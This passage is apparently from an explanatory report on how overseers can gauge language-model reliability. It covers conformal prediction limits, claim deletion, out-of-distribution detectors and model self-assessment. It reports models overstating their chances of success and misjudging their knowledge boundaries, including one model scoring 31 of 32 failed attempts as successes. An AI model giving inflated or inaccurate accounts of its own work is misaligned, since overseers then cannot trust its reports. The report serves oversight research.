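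No method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data and still give useful sets. Vovk proved this for questions with a fixed list of options. If a method guarantees at least 1 − α coverage for each question, whatever the pattern of right answers, it must include every option, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − α. This applies to almost every question that has no chance of recurring exactly. With four options and a 90% target, the sets must contain at least 3.6 options on average, which is no better than the sets from a model whose probabilities are random noise. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that the same guarantee for numerical answers forces the ranges to be infinitely wide.

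The proof uses a small group of questions, perhaps about one rare drug interaction, that is very unlikely to come up in the calibration set. It compares the real case with a hypothetical one in which the right answer to all of these questions is option D and everything else is the same. The calibration data will almost certainly look the same in both cases, so the method will give the same sets. Since the guarantee has to hold in the hypothetical case, the sets for these questions must include D 90% of the time there, and therefore in the real case as well. The same argument works for options A, B and C.

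The theorem doesn't strictly apply to text, because any written question that can come up has some chance of recurring. But the argument is only slightly weaker when that chance is small. If a question has a one-in-a-million chance of being the next one asked, a set of 1,000 calibration questions will include it at most 0.1% of the time. A method with a per-question guarantee must then still include every option at least 89.9% of the time. As Vovk points out, the exception is a question that recurs often enough to have its own calibration record.

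An overseer might settle for less, such as 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the questions. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then make up 0.5% of all questions, so even if they all fell within one group containing 10% of the questions, they would be only 5% of that group. But answer sets with 99.5% coverage are usually much larger than sets with 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical answers, no method can do substantially better than this crude approach if it must guarantee 95% coverage in every possible group of that size, including groups that nobody would think to define.

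Barber and colleagues also showed that useful guarantees are possible if the overseer limits which groups count. For instance, a patient mainly cares about similar patients, so a group could consist of everyone within a certain distance of a given case. This works only if there are enough marked cases for the number of features used to measure distance. Numerical summaries of a text's meaning often have 1,024 features. With that many, the results imply that 500 marked questions would be too few to improve on the crude approach.

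Other researchers add assumptions about the data. Lei and Wasserman's method approaches per-question coverage as the amount of data grows, if the right answers vary smoothly from one case to the next. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a method that assumes the scores follow a mixture of distributions. The overseer then has to trust the assumption, which conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

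### Guarantees for named groups

Calibrating each group separately works for prediction sets as it does for thresholds. In Vovk's experiment, with a target error rate of 5%, the ordinary method made errors on 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of genuine email. When Vovk compared each candidate label only with calibration messages that had that label, the rates were 5.2% and 5.1%. Vovk advises against having fewer than about 100 calibration examples in a typical category.

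Separate calibration doesn't work when groups overlap, as a question about a child's dose belongs with both the paediatric questions and the dosing questions. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solve this problem. They start from the fact that coverage for every individual question is equivalent to the condition

E[*f*(*X*)(*I* − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function *f*,

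where *X* is the question and *I* is 1 if the set includes the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. If *f* equals 1 for all questions, the condition describes coverage on average. If *f* equals 1 for paediatric questions and 0 for the rest, it describes coverage for paediatric questions. Requiring the condition for every *f* would run into the impossibility results, so Gibbs and colleagues let the overseer choose a limited family of functions.

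For named groups, the cut-off becomes a sum of adjustments, one for each group the question belongs to. The method fits these adjustments by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the scores instead of their average. Coverage within each group is then at least 1 − α, and at most

1 − α + *g*/((*n* + 1)*q*),

where *g* is the number of groups and *q* is the group's share of the questions. With five groups, 999 calibration questions and a 90% target, coverage for a group that makes up 20% of the questions will be between 90% and 92.5%. For a group that makes up 2%, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, so it no longer rules out sets that contain almost everything. Gibbs and colleagues also have a randomised version that achieves exactly 90% in each group.

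These guarantees still hold if the mix of the named groups changes, because each group has its own coverage. They don't apply to a group that the overseer hasn't named, and within each group, coverage is still only an average. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) therefore describes this approach as a partial way around the impossibility result.

### Deleting claims from free text

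Most questions to a language model have no fixed list of options. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) addressed this by treating a vague statement as a set of more specific ones. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for every specific birthplace in Kentucky, and it is true exactly when his birthplace is one of them. Making an answer vaguer therefore enlarges the set, and the easiest way to make a long answer vaguer is to delete some of its claims.

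Their method splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. For each calibration answer, someone marks the false claims, and the method finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed them all. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, it takes the 90th smallest of these cut-offs, then deletes from each new answer every claim that scores at or below it. By the same ranking argument as before, at least 90% of the shortened answers will contain no false claims.

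Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The share of answers without a false claim rose from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while the answers kept most of their claims. They marked only 25 biographies, which is a small sample.

The single-answer trap has a counterpart here, because an answer counts as correct if the method deletes every claim in it. If the method emptied 40% of the answers, all of the errors would fall in the other 60%, so a 90% guarantee would allow one in six of those remaining answers to contain a false claim.

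The method can also remove so much of an answer that little of use remains. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied it to medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model. With a 90% target, it kept only 24% of the claims on average. They raised this to 39% by learning the best combination of four confidence scores. When they asked how often a shingles vaccine is required, the method removed nearly the whole answer at the 90% target.

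Their remedy is to let the guarantee vary with the question. The overseer decides how much of each answer to keep, and the method estimates the probability that the remaining text is free of false claims. With a target of keeping at least 70% of the claims, the method left the shingles answer almost intact and gave it a 63% probability of containing no false claims. Across the medical questions, these probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were free of false claims. Such an answer is easier to use than a nearly empty one, but it comes with a calibrated confidence score instead of a fixed guarantee, so the overseer again has to decide whether 63% is good enough.

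Cherian and colleagues also found that the original guarantee was uneven across subjects. In over 8,500 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, using one cut-off for everyone produced error rates that varied with the person's popularity, measured by views of their Wikipedia page. They then grouped the biographies by page views and applied the group method of Gibbs and colleagues, which brought each group's error rate close to the target by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. But the confidence scores were so weak on this task that the researchers counted a biography with up to three false claims as acceptable.

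These experiments also used language models to mark the claims. In the medical test, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and a language model had written many of the reference answers. The 90% and 63% figures are therefore probabilities of agreeing with a reference answer, as judged by a model.

Deleting claims one at a time causes further trouble when the claims depend on each other. A mathematical argument, for example, may fail if it loses a step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by keeping a step only if the steps that support it are also kept. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this requires a correct map of the dependencies between steps, which may not be available in practice.

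Even when the remaining claims are all true, the text can be disjointed or leave out what the user needed. A language model can rewrite it into fluent prose, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the rewriting may introduce new false claims. The paper proposes calibrating how the model generates answers, so that it produces complete responses from a high-confidence region without needing to delete claims afterwards.

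## Detecting questions unlike the training data

The guarantees behind tested thresholds and prediction sets no longer hold when the questions change, and the overseer may not notice. A system learns from examples and may have little basis for answering questions far from them. Novelty detection scores how unlike the training data each question is, so that the system can abstain when a question is too unfamiliar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that a model shouldn't make predictions on inputs that differ from its training data.

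A novelty detector could also work without a pharmacist to grade a calibration set. Someone can often see that a question is unfamiliar without knowing the answer, as when a patient asks the clinic's model about a drug approved last month.

### Four scores for unfamiliarity

Researchers developed most of these detectors for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. For an input *x*, the classifier computes a number *f*ᵢ(*x*), known as a logit, for each label *i*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

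*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ).

The simplest score is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any answer, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that this score, the maximum softmax probability, works well when the new inputs are very different. A classifier for ten kinds of object separated its own test pictures from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a familiar input had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a new one. The score did much worse when the difference was subtle. For a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, which read more like newspaper text. The program's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

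One weakness of this score is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 4 and 4 give exactly the same probabilities as 8, 0 and 0, although the network responded more strongly in the first case. Liu and colleagues' energy score keeps that information:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*)).

A higher energy score marks an input as less familiar to a classifier. In one example, a classifier trained on objects gave a familiar picture a confidence (maximum softmax probability) of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, a filter based on maximum softmax probability also accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over six test sets, while one based on energy accepted 33%. The average AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.91 for maximum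 softmax probability and 0.92 for energy.

Another approach looks at the network's features, the numbers it computes internally just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average features *μ* for each label and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The score for a new input with features *h*(*x*) is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest average:

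min over labels *c* of (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the training average, relative to their normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, being 5 units from the average adds 25 to the squared distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 10. Lee and colleagues combined such distances from several layers of the network and slightly altered each input to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs further. The full method flagged 96% of house-number pictures as unfamiliar while accepting 95% of pictures of familiar objects. At the same acceptance rate, maximum softmax probability flagged 32%.

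The remaining score, and seemingly the most direct, is an input's likelihood under a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training data, *p*(*x*). An overseer could reject any input with a low likelihood, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. They trained a model on pictures of animals and vehicles, then measured how many bits per dimension it needed to encode new pictures. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The model needed 3.46 bits for new pictures of animals and vehicles, but only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per picture on average, which corresponds to a likelihood about 2<sup>3,300</sup> times higher.

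A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihoods to pictures of animals and vehicles than to pictures of house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to how much the pixels vary in each set of pictures, which has little to do with what the pictures show.

### Why the scores can miss new inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures reflect a misconceived approach, not just poor scores. Mahalanobis distance measures whether an input produces unusual features, while softmax and energy scores mostly reflect how sure the network is about which of its labels to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data, although inputs from a different source sometimes do produce unusual features or leave the network unsure.

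The paper's simplest demonstration used a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so when this one was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

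To test whether a better score could help, Li and colleagues built an oracle. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet pictures from those of new pictures. A real detector can't be trained this way because nobody knows in advance what the new inputs will be. Even so, the oracle couldn't fully separate the harder sets of new pictures from ImageNet. A linear classifier only approximates the best possible detector, so its performance isn't a strict upper limit, but the result suggests that the features lacked some of the necessary information.

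Even when a model's features distinguish new pictures from familiar ones, a detector may not use the right features. Keeping only the directions in the feature space that best separated the two raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of new pictures made the detector worse on others.

Scores based on uncertainty have further problems. A network can be unsure how to label a familiar photograph that shows several objects, and the scores separated such photographs from new ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often highly confident about pictures of striped textures, for which they had no label. Across 14 networks and three sets of new pictures, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted about two-thirds of the new ones.

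Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies:

- **Larger models.** Bigger networks with more training data did better, but improvement on the hardest set was very slow. With the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, and the practical scores fell further short.
- **Ensembles.** Another method trains several networks and treats their disagreement as a sign of novelty. More training data makes the networks agree more, including on new inputs, even though new kinds of input haven't become any rarer. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in a related method, whose detection got worse as they added familiar data.
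- **Exposure to outliers.** Developers can train a network to be unsure about a sample of unrelated pictures. This helped with most new kinds of object but not with handwritten digits, and it reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects photographed or processed differently.

Researchers also tried adding an extra label for "anything else". One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters or mice, which were closer to the classes it was trained to recognise.

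Likelihood has a related flaw. Judging whether an input is new requires comparing its probability under the new source with its probability under the old one, and *p*(*x*) gives only the latter. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and new numbers from one centred on 2. A model that learns the familiar curve perfectly assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is far more likely to be new. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, would reach 0.92 because it assigns lower likelihoods to higher numbers.

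### What a detector can learn from familiar examples alone

Theorists have asked whether any method could avoid these problems. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending a 2022 conference paper) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets closer and closer to the best available detector as it receives more examples. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and new data under consideration.

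Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar data is impossible in general when it overlaps with the familiar data. It can remain impossible when they don't overlap, because many different boundaries between the two can fit a limited number of familiar examples. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere. But they find conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when new images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style.

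Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe a case where detection works: every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance *τ* from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within *τ* of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer and fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. Without a minimum gap, detection can be impossible even if the two kinds of data don't overlap.

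An overseer who wants to rely on this result needs to know *τ* and have a measure of distance that keeps new questions away from old ones. The second requirement is hard to meet. For example, anyone can tell the dogs from the cats, but the network's features put them in nearly the same place.

### New questions and wrong answers

Even with a perfect novelty detector, an overseer couldn't tell which answers are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting new inputs as separate problems. The two are easy to confuse in image classification, where a new kind of object guarantees a wrong answer. For example, a network whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" can't label an airplane correctly. A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, so it may answer a new kind of question well.

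Suppose a system receives 900 familiar questions, of which it gets 90% right, and 100 new ones, of which it gets 70% right. If it used a perfect novelty detector to decline all 100 new questions, it would withhold 70 right answers. Its error rate on the questions it answered would fall only from 12% to 10%, because 90 of the 120 errors are on familiar questions. As a predictor of errors, the detector would have an AUROC of about 0.59.

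Li and colleagues tested detection on text, using a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tried to detect sentence pairs taken from image captions. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, the scores also accepted 95% to 96% of the new ones, which is no better than chance. On a more distant task, adapted from questions about Wikipedia, they accepted 83% to 88%. The scores failed to detect novelty, but the caption pairs pose the same task as the training data, so a model could judge them correctly, and an overseer might then want the detector to accept them. Li and colleagues say that developers should often want a system to cope with a change, such as scans from a different hospital, instead of flagging it.

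Defenders of novelty detection can reply that the scores catch large differences. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. A filter that stops corrupted files or questions sent to the wrong system is useful even if it misses subtler cases.

Training on examples of novelty may also help more than the hamster example suggests. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) trained a detector to separate a classifier's outputs on familiar pictures from its outputs on photographs of food. They report that it also detected other kinds of picture that weren't in its training data. Their test sets included textures, cars and house numbers, which mostly look very different from one another, whereas Li and colleagues' hardest cases closely resembled familiar classes. Detectors like this are probably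 good at recognising large differences but unreliable on small ones.

An overseer can also train the detector to predict failure instead of novelty, as Terven and colleagues did with their learned selector. Failure is what the overseer cares about, but learning to predict it requires answers marked right or wrong, which novelty detection was supposed to avoid. The predictor can also meet questions unlike its own training data, and Terven and colleagues' selector did badly on a second dataset. As questions move away from those in training, the same confidence score can correspond to a different accuracy, and there are limits to how well anyone can estimate accuracy after such a shift.

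### What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

The training data for a small image classifier is a known set of pictures. Leading language models, however, learn from much of the public web and many other sources, and outsiders usually can't inspect this data. So a question that looks new to the overseer may appear many times in the training data.

Overlap between training and test data has already confused tests of detection. Some of the networks that Li and colleagues examined were much better than others at flagging a set of supposedly new pictures. Before their final training on ImageNet, those networks had been trained on a larger collection that contained the same pictures, which is why they could pick them out.

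The overseer also has to choose how finely to describe the data, and the right level of detail can't be derived mathematically. Almost every question differs in wording from everything in the training text, so novelty has to mean a difference that matters. Li and colleagues imagine a collection of pictures with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures are of dogs and each breed is equally common within its species, a model of individual breeds would rate a typical dog 100 times less likely than a typical cat, while a model of species would rate them equally likely. Similarly, a question about a rare interaction between two common drugs is familiar as a question about drugs but unfamiliar as a question about that pair.

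A language model can calculate the likelihood of a question's text, but that likelihood depends on the phrasing as well as the subject. A misspelt question about aspirin might get a lower likelihood than a fluent question about a drug that doesn't exist.

An overseer might count how often a fact appears in the training text, assuming that models learn often-repeated facts more reliably. If the text isn't available, the overseer can use a public measure of popularity in place of the count, as Cherian and colleagues did with Wikipedia page views in their work on biographies. But a person's popularity is only a rough guide to how often a particular fact about them appears, since even a famous person's birthplace can be rarely mentioned. Frequency is also a poor guide when a mistake is widely repeated, or when the answer has to be worked out from several common facts.

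### Training cut-off dates

The date when the training data ends is easier to use. Developers often publish it, and a non-expert can usually tell whether a question concerns something that happened later. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this boundary with dated questions about news events. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 answered without supporting text and were told to abstain if they couldn't answer. On questions about events after their training data ended, they got 1.3% to 10.0% right.

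Both models made mistakes on questions about events before the cut-off. Of 1,825 such questions, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly (78%) and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749 (41%). The date therefore gives the overseer good reason to distrust an unaided answer about a later event, but little reason to trust one about an earlier event.

Access to current documents changes which questions a model can answer. When Lai and Huang gave GPT-5.1 a passage containing the right answer, it correctly answered 87% of the questions about later events. But when they planted a false answer in the passage and told the model to resolve any conflict by choosing the answer it believed, it adopted the false answer for 43% of earlier events and 92% of later ones. The model had little knowledge of later events to check the passage against, so its answers about them were only about as reliable as the passage.

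Published dates can also be misleading. For the benchmark *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (November 2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues asked models to pick the right value for American economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. For numerical facts, they counted only questions where repeating the previous month's figure would give the wrong answer. Guessing would then score about 27%. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020.

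For GPT-5, this measured boundary fell in the third quarter of 2024, matching the date its developer gives. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell in the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before the stated date of December 2023. Such gaps likely arise in part because people keep writing about events for years, so the last months before a cut-off appear less often in the training text. An overseer who relied on Llama's stated date would have trusted it on more than two years of figures for which its answers were little better than guesses. The exact quarter depends on the definition of the boundary, but a gap of six or seven quarters between Llama's knowledge and its claims to knowledge remained when Qian and colleagues changed that definition.

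The test measured whether a model claimed to know a fact by offering each possible value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with an admission that it was guessing. GPT-5 was right on 76% of the controlled facts but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. It was right on 95% of those it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it didn't know.

Qian and colleagues regard this as a serious problem because they want to test whether models can forecast, which requires facts the model really doesn't know. An overseer who wants reliable answers has less reason to worry. Accepting only the facts that GPT-5 claimed to know would have kept errors to about 5%, though it would also have discarded roughly 44% of the model's right answers. GPT-5 also disclaimed knowledge of essentially every fact after its measured boundary. Trusting the claims of two small Qwen models would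 have been far more dangerous, since they claimed to know about 70% of the facts and were right on only 36% to 37% of the controlled ones.

A model's claims of ignorance are also more reliable on some subjects than others. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of share prices, while its claims about interest-rate decisions roughly matched its accuracy. The wording of the request mattered even more. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

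## Asking the system whether it can answer

Qian and colleagues got their evidence about GPT-5 partly by asking it which facts it had learned. Anyone can do the same with any question, and it takes almost no effort. The reason to ask is that a model may hold information about its own reliability that no outsider has. A model that has learned a fact tends to put most of its probability on one answer, while a model that is guessing spreads it over several, and this difference exists before anyone marks the answer.

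Some evidence suggests that models can use this information. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested this ability without relying on models' self-reports. The method comes from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can show it, for instance by declining a trial. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong signs of assessing their confidence in an answer and acting on it.

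### Judging an answer and predicting one

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) distinguishes two estimates a model can give. P(True) is the chance that an answer it has already produced is right. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the chance that it will answer correctly, estimated from the question alone. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand et al., 2026) treats P(IK) as its direct predecessor.

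With P(IK), the clinic could send a question to the pharmacist before the model has written a plausible answer. P(True) draws on more information, since the model may spot a mistake in its finished answer, but having an answer can also make it overconfident. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, cite two earlier comparisons in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) report in *Blind Spots* that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, completed one computing task in only 1 of 32 attempts. It had estimated its chance of success at 18% beforehand, but when it reviewed the finished attempts, it scored 31 of them as successes.

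### Stated confidence, repeated answers and probes

The simplest method is to ask the system how confident it is, as a percentage. This works even when the developer reveals nothing about the model's internals. But the percentage is generated text like any other, and it may reflect how people usually write about confidence more than anything inside the model.

An overseer can avoid this by sampling, which means asking the system the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Free-text answers are harder to compare because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "4 grams" and "4,000 mg". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures disagreement between the answers' meanings. The simplest form of the method has three steps.

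1. Sample several answers to the same question, say ten.
2. Use a language model to judge which answers imply each other, and group those together.
3. Calculate the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c, where *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*.

If all ten answers give a maximum dose of 4 grams, whatever their wording, the entropy is 0. If six give 4 grams, three give 3 grams and one gives 2 grams, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten give different doses, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

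Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, which they define as arbitrary and incorrect answers. An arbitrary answer is likely to change from one attempt to the next, so the entropy is high. They describe confabulations as only a subset of hallucinations. The method misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because its entropy is 0. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, which suggests the method as a safety check for medical use, reports that it consistently detected errors better than the probabilities of individual words did.

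A probe starts from the long list of numbers, **h**, that the model computes internally while processing a question. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

confidence = σ(**v** · **h**), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

A developer finds the weights **v** from questions on which the model's success or failure is already known. Someone who uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't do this, because they can't see **h**. But probes provide some of the best evidence that models contain more information than appears in their output. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites probes that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, whether a model needed a tool for a task. The probes did far better than the model's written reasoning about the same decision.

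### Overconfidence on single tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they could solve, with an AUROC above 0.5. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, although the Claude models improved as they became more capable.

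In a further experiment, ten models tried to fix problems in real software across 499 longer tasks. After each step, the researchers asked the model for a new estimate of its chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the problem. The Sonnet models' discrimination did improve at first, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, but it fell below its starting level as their confidence gradually rose on the other tasks too. Models trained to reason did no better than the rest. Rising confidence during a long task is therefore poor evidence that the task is going well.

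The newest models in those tests date from late 2025. In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues ran a similar test with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models at tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Its average estimate was 13 percentage points too high on one benchmark and 15 points too high on a harder one. Two small models overestimated by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41 points. All three models' estimates were lower on the harder benchmark, but they fell by less than the models' success rates did.

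On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The same estimate can correspond to very different success rates in different models, so an overseer has to check it against results for the model in use.

### Underestimating general ability

The newest models seem to make the opposite mistake about their ability in general. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 gave a similar estimate to Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model. In fact, Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

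The models also couldn't identify their own version unless it was in the operator's instructions. Variengien gave them web access and let them run code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came when models worked out how recent their training data was and inferred that they must be newer. Variengien suggests that models base these estimates more on descriptions of older models in their training text than on their own behaviour. These were quick experiments, so the explanation is tentative.

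Models can overrate themselves on single tasks while underrating themselves overall because the two estimates need different information. Predicting a model's score on an index requires information about which model it is and how it compares with others. Predicting its success on a task requires an assessment of that task, which may look routine until something goes wrong. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of tasks. Its predictions for the individual tasks could imply a success rate of 85%, even if its overall estimate places it alongside last year's models, which solved 50%.

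Some of the difference may also come from Variengien testing newer models than Barkan and colleagues did. Models also aren't always overconfident on single questions. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right about most of the facts it reported not knowing. Still, a model's rating of its skill at pharmacology is probably less useful to the clinic than its estimate for the question at hand.

### Training a model to assess itself

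Yang and colleagues trained models to choose, before attempting a question, between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. They first had each model try every question five times. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were, since guessing succeeds more often on multiple-choice questions. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 when the model chose to solve a solvable question or delegate an unsolvable one, and −1 otherwise.

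They scored the choices by macro F1, which averages how well a model does on each of the two decisions. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always attempts the question can't score above 0.5. The untrained Qwen models scored close to 0.5.

| Model | Mathematics, before and after | Science, before and after | Solving ability kept (mathematics, science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 99%, 102% |
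| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 101%, 102% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 101%, 102% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.57 | 101%, 100% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 → 0.89 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 102%, 107% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 101%, 100% |

The last column matters because training can change the ability that the model is learning to predict. When Yang and colleagues trained models only to output the correct label, the models kept on average only 34% of their performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so the labels no longer matched what the models could do. To check that reinforcement learning had avoided this, the researchers had each trained model attempt the questions again and judged its choices against the new results. Across eight mathematics and coding settings, an average of 4.5% of questions switched between solvable and unsolvable, which is no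 more than the 5.4% they would expect from chance variation between two sets of attempts.

A model could predict well whether it can answer a question just by learning which questions are hard for language models in general. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared two Qwen models' choices on 722 programming problems with those models' success rates and with the success rates of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The choices correlated with the Qwen models' own success at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success, but with OLMoE's success at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for the Qwen models' own. The Qwen models had therefore learned something about their own abilities, but not much.

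Part of the trained model's advantage over simpler methods is that it needs less computation. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.80, only slightly better than agreement among five answers (0.78) or semantic entropy (0.75). But it wrote about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) to reach its choice, while the other two methods needed five full solutions. In a separate comparison averaged over three runs, it scored 0.85, and a probe that used only the question scored 0.71. When a much larger model took over the problems Qwen3-4B declined, overall accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. Handing over the same number of problems at random gave 72%, and handing over every problem gave 86%.

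The clinic would need a stricter definition of "solvable". A mathematics question that the model gets right only one time in five counts as solvable, although a user who asks once will usually get a wrong answer. The skill carried over unevenly to other subjects. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.63 on science, nearly as well as after training on science, but Qwen3-4B scored only 0.51.

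### Confidence that follows consistency

Training that makes a model's confidence much more accurate overall may still not help with the errors the model makes every time. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read off the probability each model gave to every option. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option.

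The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data. In medicine, for example, they trained the models on 18 fields, including surgery and pharmacology, and tested them on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the test topics was only 0.04. After training, with a probe estimating confidence, it was 0.73. The baseline used stated percentages because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so some of the rise could come from switching to a probe.

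Yax and colleagues then examined what the trained estimates were following. They compared them with accuracy and also with output consistency, defined as

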